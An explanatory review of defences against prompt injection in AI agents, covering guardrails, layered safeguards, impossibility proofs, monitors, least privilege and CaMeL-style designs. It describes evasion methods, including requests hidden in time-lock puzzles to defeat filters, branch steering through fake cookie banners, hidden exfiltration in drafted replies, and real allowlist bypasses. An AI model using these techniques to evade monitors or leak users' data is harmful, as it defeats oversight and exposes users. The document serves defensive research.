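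### Is a breakable guardrail still worth having?

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. When they attacked the detectors, they also gave the automated search each detector's confidence score. Few real attackers have that information, and many can't send hundreds of emails before somebody notices. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

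A guardrail can also remain partly effective after the attacker adapts. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) evaluates a guard that protects agents using add-on skills. When attackers revised their attacks against the guard, it still cut the success rate of attacks on privacy and data flows from 43.3% to 8.3%. For the most difficult category, the rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%.

Whether such reductions deter anyone depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A thief will look for easier targets if each successful hijacking costs $30 and earns $20, but a spy who wants one company's plans will pay more. An attacker can also send a successful text to everyone who uses the same guardrail, so the cost per victim may be small even when the first success was expensive.

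This is why quick patching matters. A patch can't undo the first theft, but it can stop the same text from working on later victims. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) argues for defences that learn from the attacks they meet, because an attacker can use each failure to improve against a defence that stays fixed. In its jailbreak tests, a guard that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted.

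Limiting an attacker's attempts may help more than hiding information from them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested lightweight defences on two open models. Allowing attackers ten attempts raised the jailbreak success rate by 8 to 40 percentage points compared with a fixed benchmark. On one of the models, most of the increase remained even when the attacker never saw a response.

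### When layers fail together

Combining guardrails seems an obvious remedy. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if both miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of attacks that get past both is:

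p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks on agents' proposed actions miss the same ones. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% alone, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, almost exactly what independence predicts.

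The difference makes sense because the rules use ordinary code to match patterns and don't depend on a model's judgement. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered guardrails, warns that layers fail together when they share training data, underlying models, policy categories or infrastructure. Layers can also fail together because some actions are hard for any judge to recognise as dangerous, and Yang could not separate that effect from similarities between the judges. The test also had no adaptive attacker. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched, then concentrate on fooling the judge.

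Extra layers also add false alarms, since any one of them can block legitimate work. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven jailbreak safeguards and found that it refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from measurements of the separate layers.

Layers can also interfere with each other in an agent. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 single defences and stacks on AgentDojo. One stack of four layers stopped every static attack, but the agent completed only 5% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 80% when undefended. In many of the failed tasks, one layer had removed or reworded information that another needed. A stack of two different layers, which marked the boundaries of outside text and restricted the available tools, let through 0.4% of static attacks while the agent completed 77.5% of its tasks. Each stack let through 8% of the attacks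 tailored to it, so in that test the four-layer stack left the agent far less useful and no harder to hijack than the two-layer stack did.

A layer that doesn't rely on a model's judgement may add more protection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked each response before it reached the user.

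## Is there a proof that no guardrail can be complete?

Experts who doubt that anyone will fully solve prompt injection are mostly generalising from failures of particular guardrails, and somebody might still build a better one. Several recent papers try to prove mathematically that no guardrail can be complete, but each proof relies on assumptions that exclude some guardrails already in use.

### Filters that run faster than the model

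*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that read a prompt and either pass it to a language model or reject it. The developer can query the model while building the filter but can't see the model's internals, and the finished filter runs much faster than the model. The filter must accept almost all innocent prompts. The attacker in the paper is a user, but a filter that screens an agent's incoming email faces much the same problem.

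The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve, and running many computers in parallel doesn't speed this up much. The original version starts with two large secret primes, p and q, and their product n. The solver receives n and a random number r, and has to square r again and again, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

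solution = r^(2^t) mod n

The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut because they know p and q. Replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) gives the same answer in far fewer steps. For example, let n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver who squares 2 ten times, modulo 77, gets 16. The creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they divide 2^10 (1,024) by 6 × 10, keep the remainder of 4, and calculate 2^4, which is also 16. Nobody has proved that a solver without the primes needs all t steps, but long experience in cryptography supports the assumption.

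Let G be any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. If time-lock puzzles of this kind are secure, there is a model M′ and a source of hostile prompts G′ such that G′ can get M′ to produce harmful output, and yet for every filter F that runs much faster than M′:

Pr[F rejects a prompt from G′] ≈ Pr[F rejects a prompt from G]

A filter that passes nearly all innocent prompts must therefore pass nearly all the hostile ones too. "Much faster" means that the model takes about t steps to solve the puzzle, while the filter runs for far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't give ε a value, so a developer can't use it to work out whether a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power is too weak.

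In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in the randomness of ordinary text. A program that generates text picks each word partly at random. The attacker encrypts the request with the puzzle's solution as the key, which produces a string that looks random. The attacker then uses this string in place of the random numbers to generate an innocent-looking prompt. M′ reconstructs the string from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the string from real random numbers.

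The proof's main practical weakness is that it relies on M′, a model built to search every prompt for a hidden puzzle. Ball and colleagues concede that this may seem contrived. They have proved that fast filters can't protect every possible model, which leaves open whether they can protect existing ones. They argue that an outside body may have to filter a model it can't inspect, so its filter should work whatever the model does. They also point out that seemingly contrived flaws have mattered before, as when an attacker used one in 2016 to steal over $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts. Their argument is a good reason to worry about a model from an untrusted supplier, who could build in such behaviour. It matters less to a company screening emails for a model it trained itself, because an ordinary model doesn't reconstruct hidden random numbers from the wording of an email.

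Two variants of the theorem don't need time-lock puzzles and cover more powerful filters, including any that run in polynomial time (their running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem). But in one variant the model shares a secret key with the attacker, and in the other the attacker encrypts requests with the model's public key, so both assume even more clearly that the model helps the attacker.

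A later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), argues that the gap in computing power is realistic. Large filters are slow and expensive, so companies use small ones. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. In small experiments, known jailbreaks generally got past two small filters more often when they were disguised so that recovering them took some work. This suggests that attackers can exploit the gap, but a better filter could learn to undo simple disguises, though not a time-lock puzzle.

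The 2026 version concludes that filtering requires about as much computing power as the model and access to the model's internals, but the theorem shows only that some models defeat every fast external filter. It doesn't cover filters as powerful as the model, probes that read the model's activations, training, or rules about which actions an agent may take. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about approvals that an agent can't check does apply to powerful filters, because extra computing power doesn't supply missing evidence.

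### Harm that an output filter can't recognise

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, although filtering a model's output should be easier because the filter can see both the prompt and the answer. This result holds even for a filter that uses more computing power than the model.

The proof starts with any model M and a measure H of how harmful each output is. It then constructs a second model M′ and a second measure H′. The outputs of M′ are harmful according to H′, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the outputs of M. As before, the output contains a hidden puzzle, but this one is so hard that only H′ can solve it. H′ represents what eventually happens in the world. Nobody has to run it as a program, so the proof doesn't need to limit its running time.

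The result therefore depends on a definition of harm chosen to make filtering hard. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. A few lines of code, by contrast, can detect an agent's attempt to email tax documents to an address outside an approved list.

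Another theorem covers filters that can edit a prompt as well as reject it. It assumes a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in text, that survives every edit the filter is allowed to make. No known watermark survives all edits, so the theorem doesn't apply to a filter that can rewrite prompts completely.

### The boundary between safe and unsafe

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, also study defences that rewrite prompts, but their argument is geometric and doesn't limit the defender's computing power. They treat prompts as points in a space X. A function f scores how far the model misbehaves on each prompt, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The defence is a function D that turns each prompt x into D(x) before the model reads it. Ideally, it would have three properties:

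- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: safe prompts stay as they are, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- Completeness: every rewritten prompt is safe, so f(D(x)) < τ for all x.

The theorem is that no defence can have all three if X is connected (all in one piece), f is continuous, and both safe and unsafe prompts exist. X must also meet a mild technical condition, that any two points can be separated. A computer has checked the proofs in the formal language Lean, so the mathematics is not in doubt. The theorem applies in practice only if real prompts and real defences meet these conditions.

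Suppose, for example, that prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and the threshold τ is 0.5. The defence must leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. These numbers get arbitrarily close to 0.5, so a continuous defence must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the defence isn't complete.

This failure is very slight. The defence D(x) = min(x, 0.5) is continuous, leaves every safe prompt alone and never lets a score rise above 0.5. It fails only because a score of exactly 0.5 doesn't count as safe. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign, the theorem is "true but harmless". A developer could arrange this by setting the threshold a little below the level at which harm begins, though this would also alter a few more harmless prompts.

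Another theorem in the paper gives conditions under which some prompts stay above the threshold. Let z be a boundary point that the defence leaves unchanged, K the most that the defence can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ the most that the score changes per unit of distance when the defence moves a prompt. A prompt x remains unsafe after rewriting if:

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) × distance(x, z)

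At these prompts, the danger rises too steeply for the defence to bring it down. But there may be no such prompts. There are none on the line above or in any space where the score is equally steep in all directions.

Bhatt and colleagues checked this theorem on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour with 82 filled cells, 66 of them unsafe. They designed a smooth defence that moved points but barely lowered their scores. Under the theorem, three particular cells had to remain unsafe. They did, and 65 others were also unsafe afterwards. When the researchers dropped the theorem's requirement of continuity and let a defence jump up to eight grid steps to a safer cell, no unsafe cells remained. None of these defences rewrote real prompts, so the exercise tests the mathematics more than it tests any guardrail.

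The paper also applies its formulas to agents that pass material through a chain of tools and concludes that longer chains are harder to defend, but the formulas don't support this. If each of n steps can double the difference between two inputs, the whole chain can multiply it by 2^n. The formula limits how far below the threshold a defence can push a prompt near the boundary, and a bigger multiplier loosens that limit. The paper reports no experiment on chains.

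### Does the boundary argument apply to text?

Real prompts are sequences of tokens, with nothing halfway between one sequence and the next, so the space of prompts is not connected and no series of safe prompts converges on a boundary. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of measured scores, and that the theorem then applies to that surface. But the boundary point might lie between real prompts, in which case no attacker could type it.

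They also prove a version for finite sets, which needs no continuity. A defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe must turn two different prompts into the same one. If it rewrites an unsafe prompt u as a safe prompt v, then u and v both come out as v, because it leaves v unchanged.

A developer of an email agent would want this, because an email with a planted instruction should be rewritten to the same text as the email without it. Bhatt and colleagues agree that merging prompts is how such a defence works, not a flaw. But any check for attacks has to run before the rewriting, because the rewriting removes the evidence.

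The theorem also doesn't cover defences that refuse prompts. On the line from 0 to 1, a filter could pass everything below 0.5 and replace everything else with a refusal. It would leave every safe prompt unchanged and block every unsafe one, but its response would jump at 0.5, so it wouldn't be continuous. The paper's introduction gives input classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as an example of the defences it addresses, but its statement of scope excludes hard blocklists, discrete classifiers and systems that may reject inputs. It also excludes training, output filters and human review. The trilemma therefore doesn't explain why detectors that block suspicious text failed against adaptive attacks.

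### The shortest program that outputs a prompt

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes a much broader claim, that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules for proving statements about arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. It uses a version that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, about the length of computer programs. For a string of text x and a number n, consider the statement:

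T(x): every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one string, so T(x) is true for all but finitely many strings. Yet if n is large, no reliable proof checker can confirm T(x) for even one of them. If a checker could, somebody could write a program that goes through strings and possible proofs until the checker confirms T(x) for some x, and then outputs that x. Suppose the fixed part of this program takes 1,000 bits and n is a million, which takes 20 bits to write down. The program would be 1,020 bits long, but it would output a string that supposedly requires a program of more than a million bits.

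Vassilev repeats this argument with x limited to prompts that a policy forbids, and concludes that some of them will get past the guardrails. But the unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not about whether the prompt is acceptable. A filter can block an email without finding the shortest program that outputs it. The paper defines the set that x comes from as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the policy already stops every prompt in the argument. The search in the proof also goes through these prompts one by one, which assumes that a program can list them.

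A filter can reject every prompt containing the word "invoice", even though there are infinitely many such prompts and, for a large enough n, no checker can confirm T(x) for any of them.

A second version of the theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. Its proof has an additional problem, because it doesn't rule out that every blocked prompt could be the output of a short program, which would make T(x) false for all of them. The checker would then be failing to confirm a false statement, but the proof counts that failure as the true but unprovable statement the theorem is supposed to establish. The paper's practical advice, to keep looking for new attacks and updating the policy, is sensible but doesn't depend on either version.

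There is a sound result of roughly this kind. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that could output any finite string and a policy that forbids some set of strings, B. They call a guard exact if it blocks every string in B and passes all the others. They prove that:

an exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable

A set is decidable if some algorithm can always work out whether a given string belongs to it. A list of banned phrases gives a decidable set, so an exact guard is possible, meaning one that blocks everything in the set and nothing else. The set of programs that would ever delete a user's files is not decidable. For any harmless calculation Q, there is a program that runs Q and deletes the files only after Q finishes. An exact guard would have to determine whether Q finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that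 no algorithm can do this for every calculation. Any guard that blocks all such harmful programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

This theorem also has a gap, because an exact guard exists in principle if the model's outputs have a maximum length. There are then only finitely many outputs, so the guard could be a huge table listing the right verdict for each one, though that table might be impossible to compile in practice.

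### What a monitor can enforce

The file-deleting program is much easier to stop while it is running. A monitor (software that watches a program's actions and can halt it) only has to wait until the program tries to delete something, so it never has to predict whether Q will finish. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists for any fixed list of harmful actions, as long as it sees every action and can stop each one in time.

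The limits of monitors are an old subject in computer security. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that see only the steps a program has taken so far and the one it is about to take. They can't see its later steps, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

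- It judges each run of the program on its own, without reference to other possible runs.
- A run that has broken the policy can't make up for it later.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they require that some bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. A similar rule could stop an agent from sending email once it has opened a message from a stranger. Ordinary access rules, such as a list of approved recipients, are safety properties too.

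Monitors can't enforce some promises about service. No monitor can enforce a guarantee that a user will eventually get a reply, because an unfinished run might always produce one later. A guarantee of a reply within 60 seconds is a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later dealt with such cases by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can prevent an email agent from sending a message, but it can only observe the arrival of one.

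Information flow is the more serious exception for agents that handle private data. Suppose an agent reads a user's bank balance and then writes to a stranger, "I'm free on Tuesday." The message doesn't mention money, but if the agent would have written "Wednesday" had the balance been lower, the message reveals something about the balance. The only way to detect this is to compare the run with another in which only the balance differs, and the monitor observes only one run. A policy that no information about the balance may reach outsiders therefore fails Schneider's first condition.

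A monitor can enforce a stricter policy instead, such as forbidding the agent to send anything after it has read the balance. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages. Some designers accept this loss in return for a proof of what their design prevents. A complete ban on information flow would be wrong for many agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant whose job is to tell people when the user is free.

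### The guardrail that blocks everything

The theorems rule out combining perfect security with some standard of usefulness, such as accepting innocent prompts or leaving safe ones unchanged. They don't rule out blocking every action, a policy under which nobody can hijack an agent into doing anything. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call passes the paper's own security test.

The proofs also place little limit on how good an imperfect guardrail can be. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed distribution of outputs and any probability δ, however small, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks a permitted one with probability below δ. The guard uses a list of the most common outputs, long enough to account for more than 1 − δ of all use. It passes the permitted outputs on the list and blocks everything else. If the policy is undecidable, the guard still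 makes infinitely many mistakes, but only on outputs that rarely occur. The proof doesn't provide a general method for sorting the common outputs into permitted and forbidden.

Attackers can aim for the rare outputs that a guard gets wrong, so Amer and colleagues give a separate formula for the damage. If α is the share of uses that involve an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and L is the least that each success costs, then:

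expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × L

None of the impossibility theorems establishes how often agents are attacked, how often attacks succeed, or how much each success costs. Suppose one use in 10,000 involves an attacker, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is 50 cents per use. If a payment limit caps the cost of each success at $500, the expected loss falls to half a cent per use, even though the guardrail misses as many attacks as before.

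## Can the system around the model limit what a hijacked agent can do?

A payment limit still applies even when planted text has hijacked the model. Some designers take the same approach to everything an agent does. They assume the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and build the surrounding system so that this does little damage.

### Fewer permissions

The oldest way to limit what a hijacked agent can do is least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its current task needs. An agent that summarises the day's mail needs to read the inbox but not to send email. If the harness gives it no sending tool, a planted instruction to forward tax documents can't succeed, even if the model tries to follow it. A sandbox applies the same principle to files and networks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection with little effect on a tightly sandboxed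 agent could lead to stolen data if the agent had broad access to files and stored credentials. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials.

A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate access, so checking whose account it uses doesn't help. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. Permissions are also coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, a hijacked agent can still put private data into a plausible message.

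One refinement is to grant each permission only when a step needs it and revoke it straight afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as an open research problem. The approach suits one-off jobs better than recurring ones, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with full access to an ordinary mailbox has all three, because it can read private messages, receive email from strangers, and send email. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises users never to combine all three. Removing any one prevents the theft, because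 the attacker needs a way to get instructions in, data to steal, and a way to get it out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers and widens it to cover damage as well as theft. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

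An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. Meta describes three ways for an email agent to comply. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send messages only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Reading only trusted senders' mail does not guarantee safety, because a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's text.

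An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the company's internal systems. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's answer.

In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, an optional setting that restricts one of the three capabilities, outside communication. It limits the outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison welcomes the setting because ordinary code enforces it, and considers outside communication the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making an agent far less useful. Willison also infers that ChatGPT's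 default settings don't reliably stop a determined data thief. OpenAI's head of security described the mode as a tool for people at elevated risk, who may accept some loss of function.

### CaMeL, step by step

A system can also track where each piece of data came from and restrict what the agent does with it, instead of removing a capability. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind. CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which divides an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans and has tools but never reads outside text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools.

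Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there.
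2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text in a variable that the privileged model can't read.
3. The interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin. The email came from outside and the address came from the email, so both count as untrusted.
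5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. Fetching mail is always acceptable, but sending it requires a trusted recipient. If the address isn't on the user's trusted list, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the tax documents, only the quarantined model reads it. That model has no tools, and the program has no step that searches for documents, so the attacker can't add an action to the plan. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity.

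The attacker could still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. Under the original two-model design, the reminder would then go to the attacker, as would a confidential document if the user had asked to send Bob one. CaMeL's labels and policy are meant to catch this. But they can't establish whether an address is really Bob's, so the check also interrupts the user when Bob has a new address. Isolation can similarly block a genuine approval along with a forged one.

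### The cost in lost work

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program without seeing any of the data, which makes many tasks harder. It can't work out the format of a tool's output by reading it, as an ordinary agent can, so developers have to document in advance exactly what each tool returns. It also can't adjust the plan after an unexpected result unless it has already written a branch for that case.

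Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks in which one agent delegates to others. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and 13.4 points across the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Models that plan better seem to lose less performance under the restrictions, although the loss didn't shrink steadily as models got stronger.

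They also tested security on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. They ran each model on 949 combinations of a task and an attack.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

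In the few attacks that still succeeded, one agent passed planted text to another as a trusted instruction. An extended version of CaMeL closed this gap. These results come from the fixed plan alone, because the researchers configured no policies for the interpreter to check. No attacks in the benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show what CaMeL adds for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that adaptive attacks might still succeed against it.

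Another test found a much greater loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival design, reports results for an adapted version of CaMeL on the original AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 legitimate tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, which lets the model choose its tool calls one at a time. The result is weak evidence of what CaMeL could achieve with careful tuning, because a competitor's adaptation may not perform as well as the system can.

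Planning in advance is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program that covers everything the screen might show, such as a login page or a cookie banner. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each program was fallbacks that never ran.

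Foerster and colleagues tested this design on 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete. The protected agent completed 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% when it had five attempts. Reaching 57% in practice would require somebody to recognise which attempt worked. The protected agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. The researchers see the results as evidence that many computer tasks depend less on constant observation than people had assumed, and they expect stronger planners to do better.

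### Other ways to separate planning from reading

CaMeL is one of several designs that lock in part of an agent's behaviour before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares six patterns based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. Five of the six mainly restrict the text that tools return.

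| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of commands and never sees the results | Nothing, because it never reaches the model |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
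| Dual LLM | A planner with tools handles outside text only by reference, and a model without tools reads it | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values that the program uses |

The sixth, context minimisation, deletes the user's prompt once it is no longer needed. It is meant for cases where the user is the attacker or has pasted in an attacker's text.

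The patterns suit different jobs. If a user wants to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, map-reduce works well. One model checks each file and reports only whether it is an invoice, so an attacker who plants a malicious file can get that file included but can't use it to request others. An action selector is safer still, but it would need a ready-made command for finding invoices, which removes much of the reason for using a language model.

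Information-flow control keeps more of the ordinary agent loop. In FIDES, the system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the planner still chooses one action at a time. FIDES labels messages, actions and tool results so that it can hide untrusted results from the planner and block consequential actions whose labels don't satisfy a policy. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo when given suitable policies, but attacks succeeded against every planner tested without policy checks, including FIDES.

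With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Selective hiding therefore allowed the agent to complete some tasks that strict policies would otherwise block. But calling the planner again at every step can take many tokens. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to computer use, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

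### What PlanTERS proves

Benchmarks can't show that a design stops every attack, so some researchers look for proofs. In November 2026, Dongol released PlanTERS, a mathematical framework for agents that plan before they read. It compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and runtime monitor, but whose model never follows planted instructions. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an injection reveals only what the reference agent could also have revealed.

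More exactly, let σ₁ and σ₂ be two possible values of the user's private data. A system leaks this pair if an attacker can send it the same input in both cases and see different results. The agent is relatively secure if, for every σ₁ and σ₂:

agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ reference agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂)

The attacker may need a different input to get the same leak from the reference agent. For example, an assistant might send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that makes it send the calendar reveals nothing extra, because a genuine request would have worked too. If the injection makes it also send a password reset code, the agent fails the test, because no email could get the reference agent to send the code.

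This criterion can be too weak. In Dongol's example, an agent tells an outsider whether one guess at a secret is correct. If an injection makes the agent send the whole secret, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two possible secrets, some guess would have distinguished them. A stricter version of the criterion rejects this agent.

The main theorem is about a "fence", a rule in the monitor that revokes tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the fence covers every tool an injection could call, and the agent never gets those tools back, then every plan is relatively secure, however the attacker words the text. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the model obeys injections according to a schedule fixed in advance. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

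A plan can include a lock that revokes a tool, but how well this protects data depends on when the lock takes effect. Suppose an email agent reads a stranger's message, opens the tax documents and then locks the sending tool. Text planted in the message can make the agent send the documents' contents before the lock takes effect. If the agent locks the tool just before opening the documents, the planted text may still make it send private data remembered from an earlier session. Only locking the tool before reading the stranger's message prevents the planted text from using it, but then the agent can't reply to that message.

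Dongol assesses whether 25 small example agents are secure, and the proof-checking program Isabelle verified all the proofs. Ten agents are secure, nine leak, and the verdicts on the other six depend on further assumptions, such as whether the attacker can see refused requests. Most of the ten "secure" verdicts cover only one modelled attack, so they illustrate the criterion more than they certify a product. One useful warning from the failures is that limiting an agent to one message per run doesn't prevent leaks, because an injection can use that message to send a stolen secret before the agent sends its legitimate reply.

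The framework excludes agents whose model chooses each tool call as it goes, which is how ordinary agents work. Such an agent has no plan before it reads untrusted text, so the reference agent has nothing to follow. PlanTERS also covers only information leaks. It doesn't cover an injection that deletes a user's mail without revealing anything, or any fault in the original plan.

### Attacks that stay within the plan

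Even when an agent's plan is fixed, planted text can corrupt the data it handles. If a user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the text can make the quarantined model leave out a deadline, and the summary will reach the user without breaking any rule. Replies are riskier because they can carry private information to an attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that drafts an answer to an attacker's email, where an injection makes the reading model hide such information in the draft as invisible characters. The user asked for a reply to that person, so both the action and the recipient match the request.

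An attacker can also choose which branch of its plan an agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Their computer-use plans routinely include a step for closing cookie banners, so they disguised an advertisement as a banner, and the agent clicked it and went to a site the attacker controlled. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the result, but variants of the attack got past both checks. A policy helps little, because the position of a click doesn't show what it will do.

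Labels have a related gap. Dongol models an agent that sends an outsider either a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Neither number is private, so CaMeL's normal labels allow the agent to send either, but the choice between them can reveal a fact about the user's private notes. CaMeL also has a stricter mode that labels values according to the decisions that led to them as well, but Dongol has not yet analysed that mode.

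Even a design with a sound proof depends on people writing good policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's users have to specify and maintain its rules. Willison's collection includes several cases in which researchers found a hole in a simpler rule:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved internet domains, but one of these was Anthropic's own, and researchers showed that an agent could upload a user's files there to an attacker's account.
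- Salesforce's agent could load images only from trusted domains. One of the domains had expired, so researchers registered it and collected customer data.
- Claude's web tool could not visit an address that the model had composed, but it could follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter, and the agent spelled out the user's name by following them.

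In each case the code enforced the rule as written. Anthropic and Salesforce closed the last two holes by tightening their rules, which is easier than retraining a model, but they could do so only after someone had found the holes.

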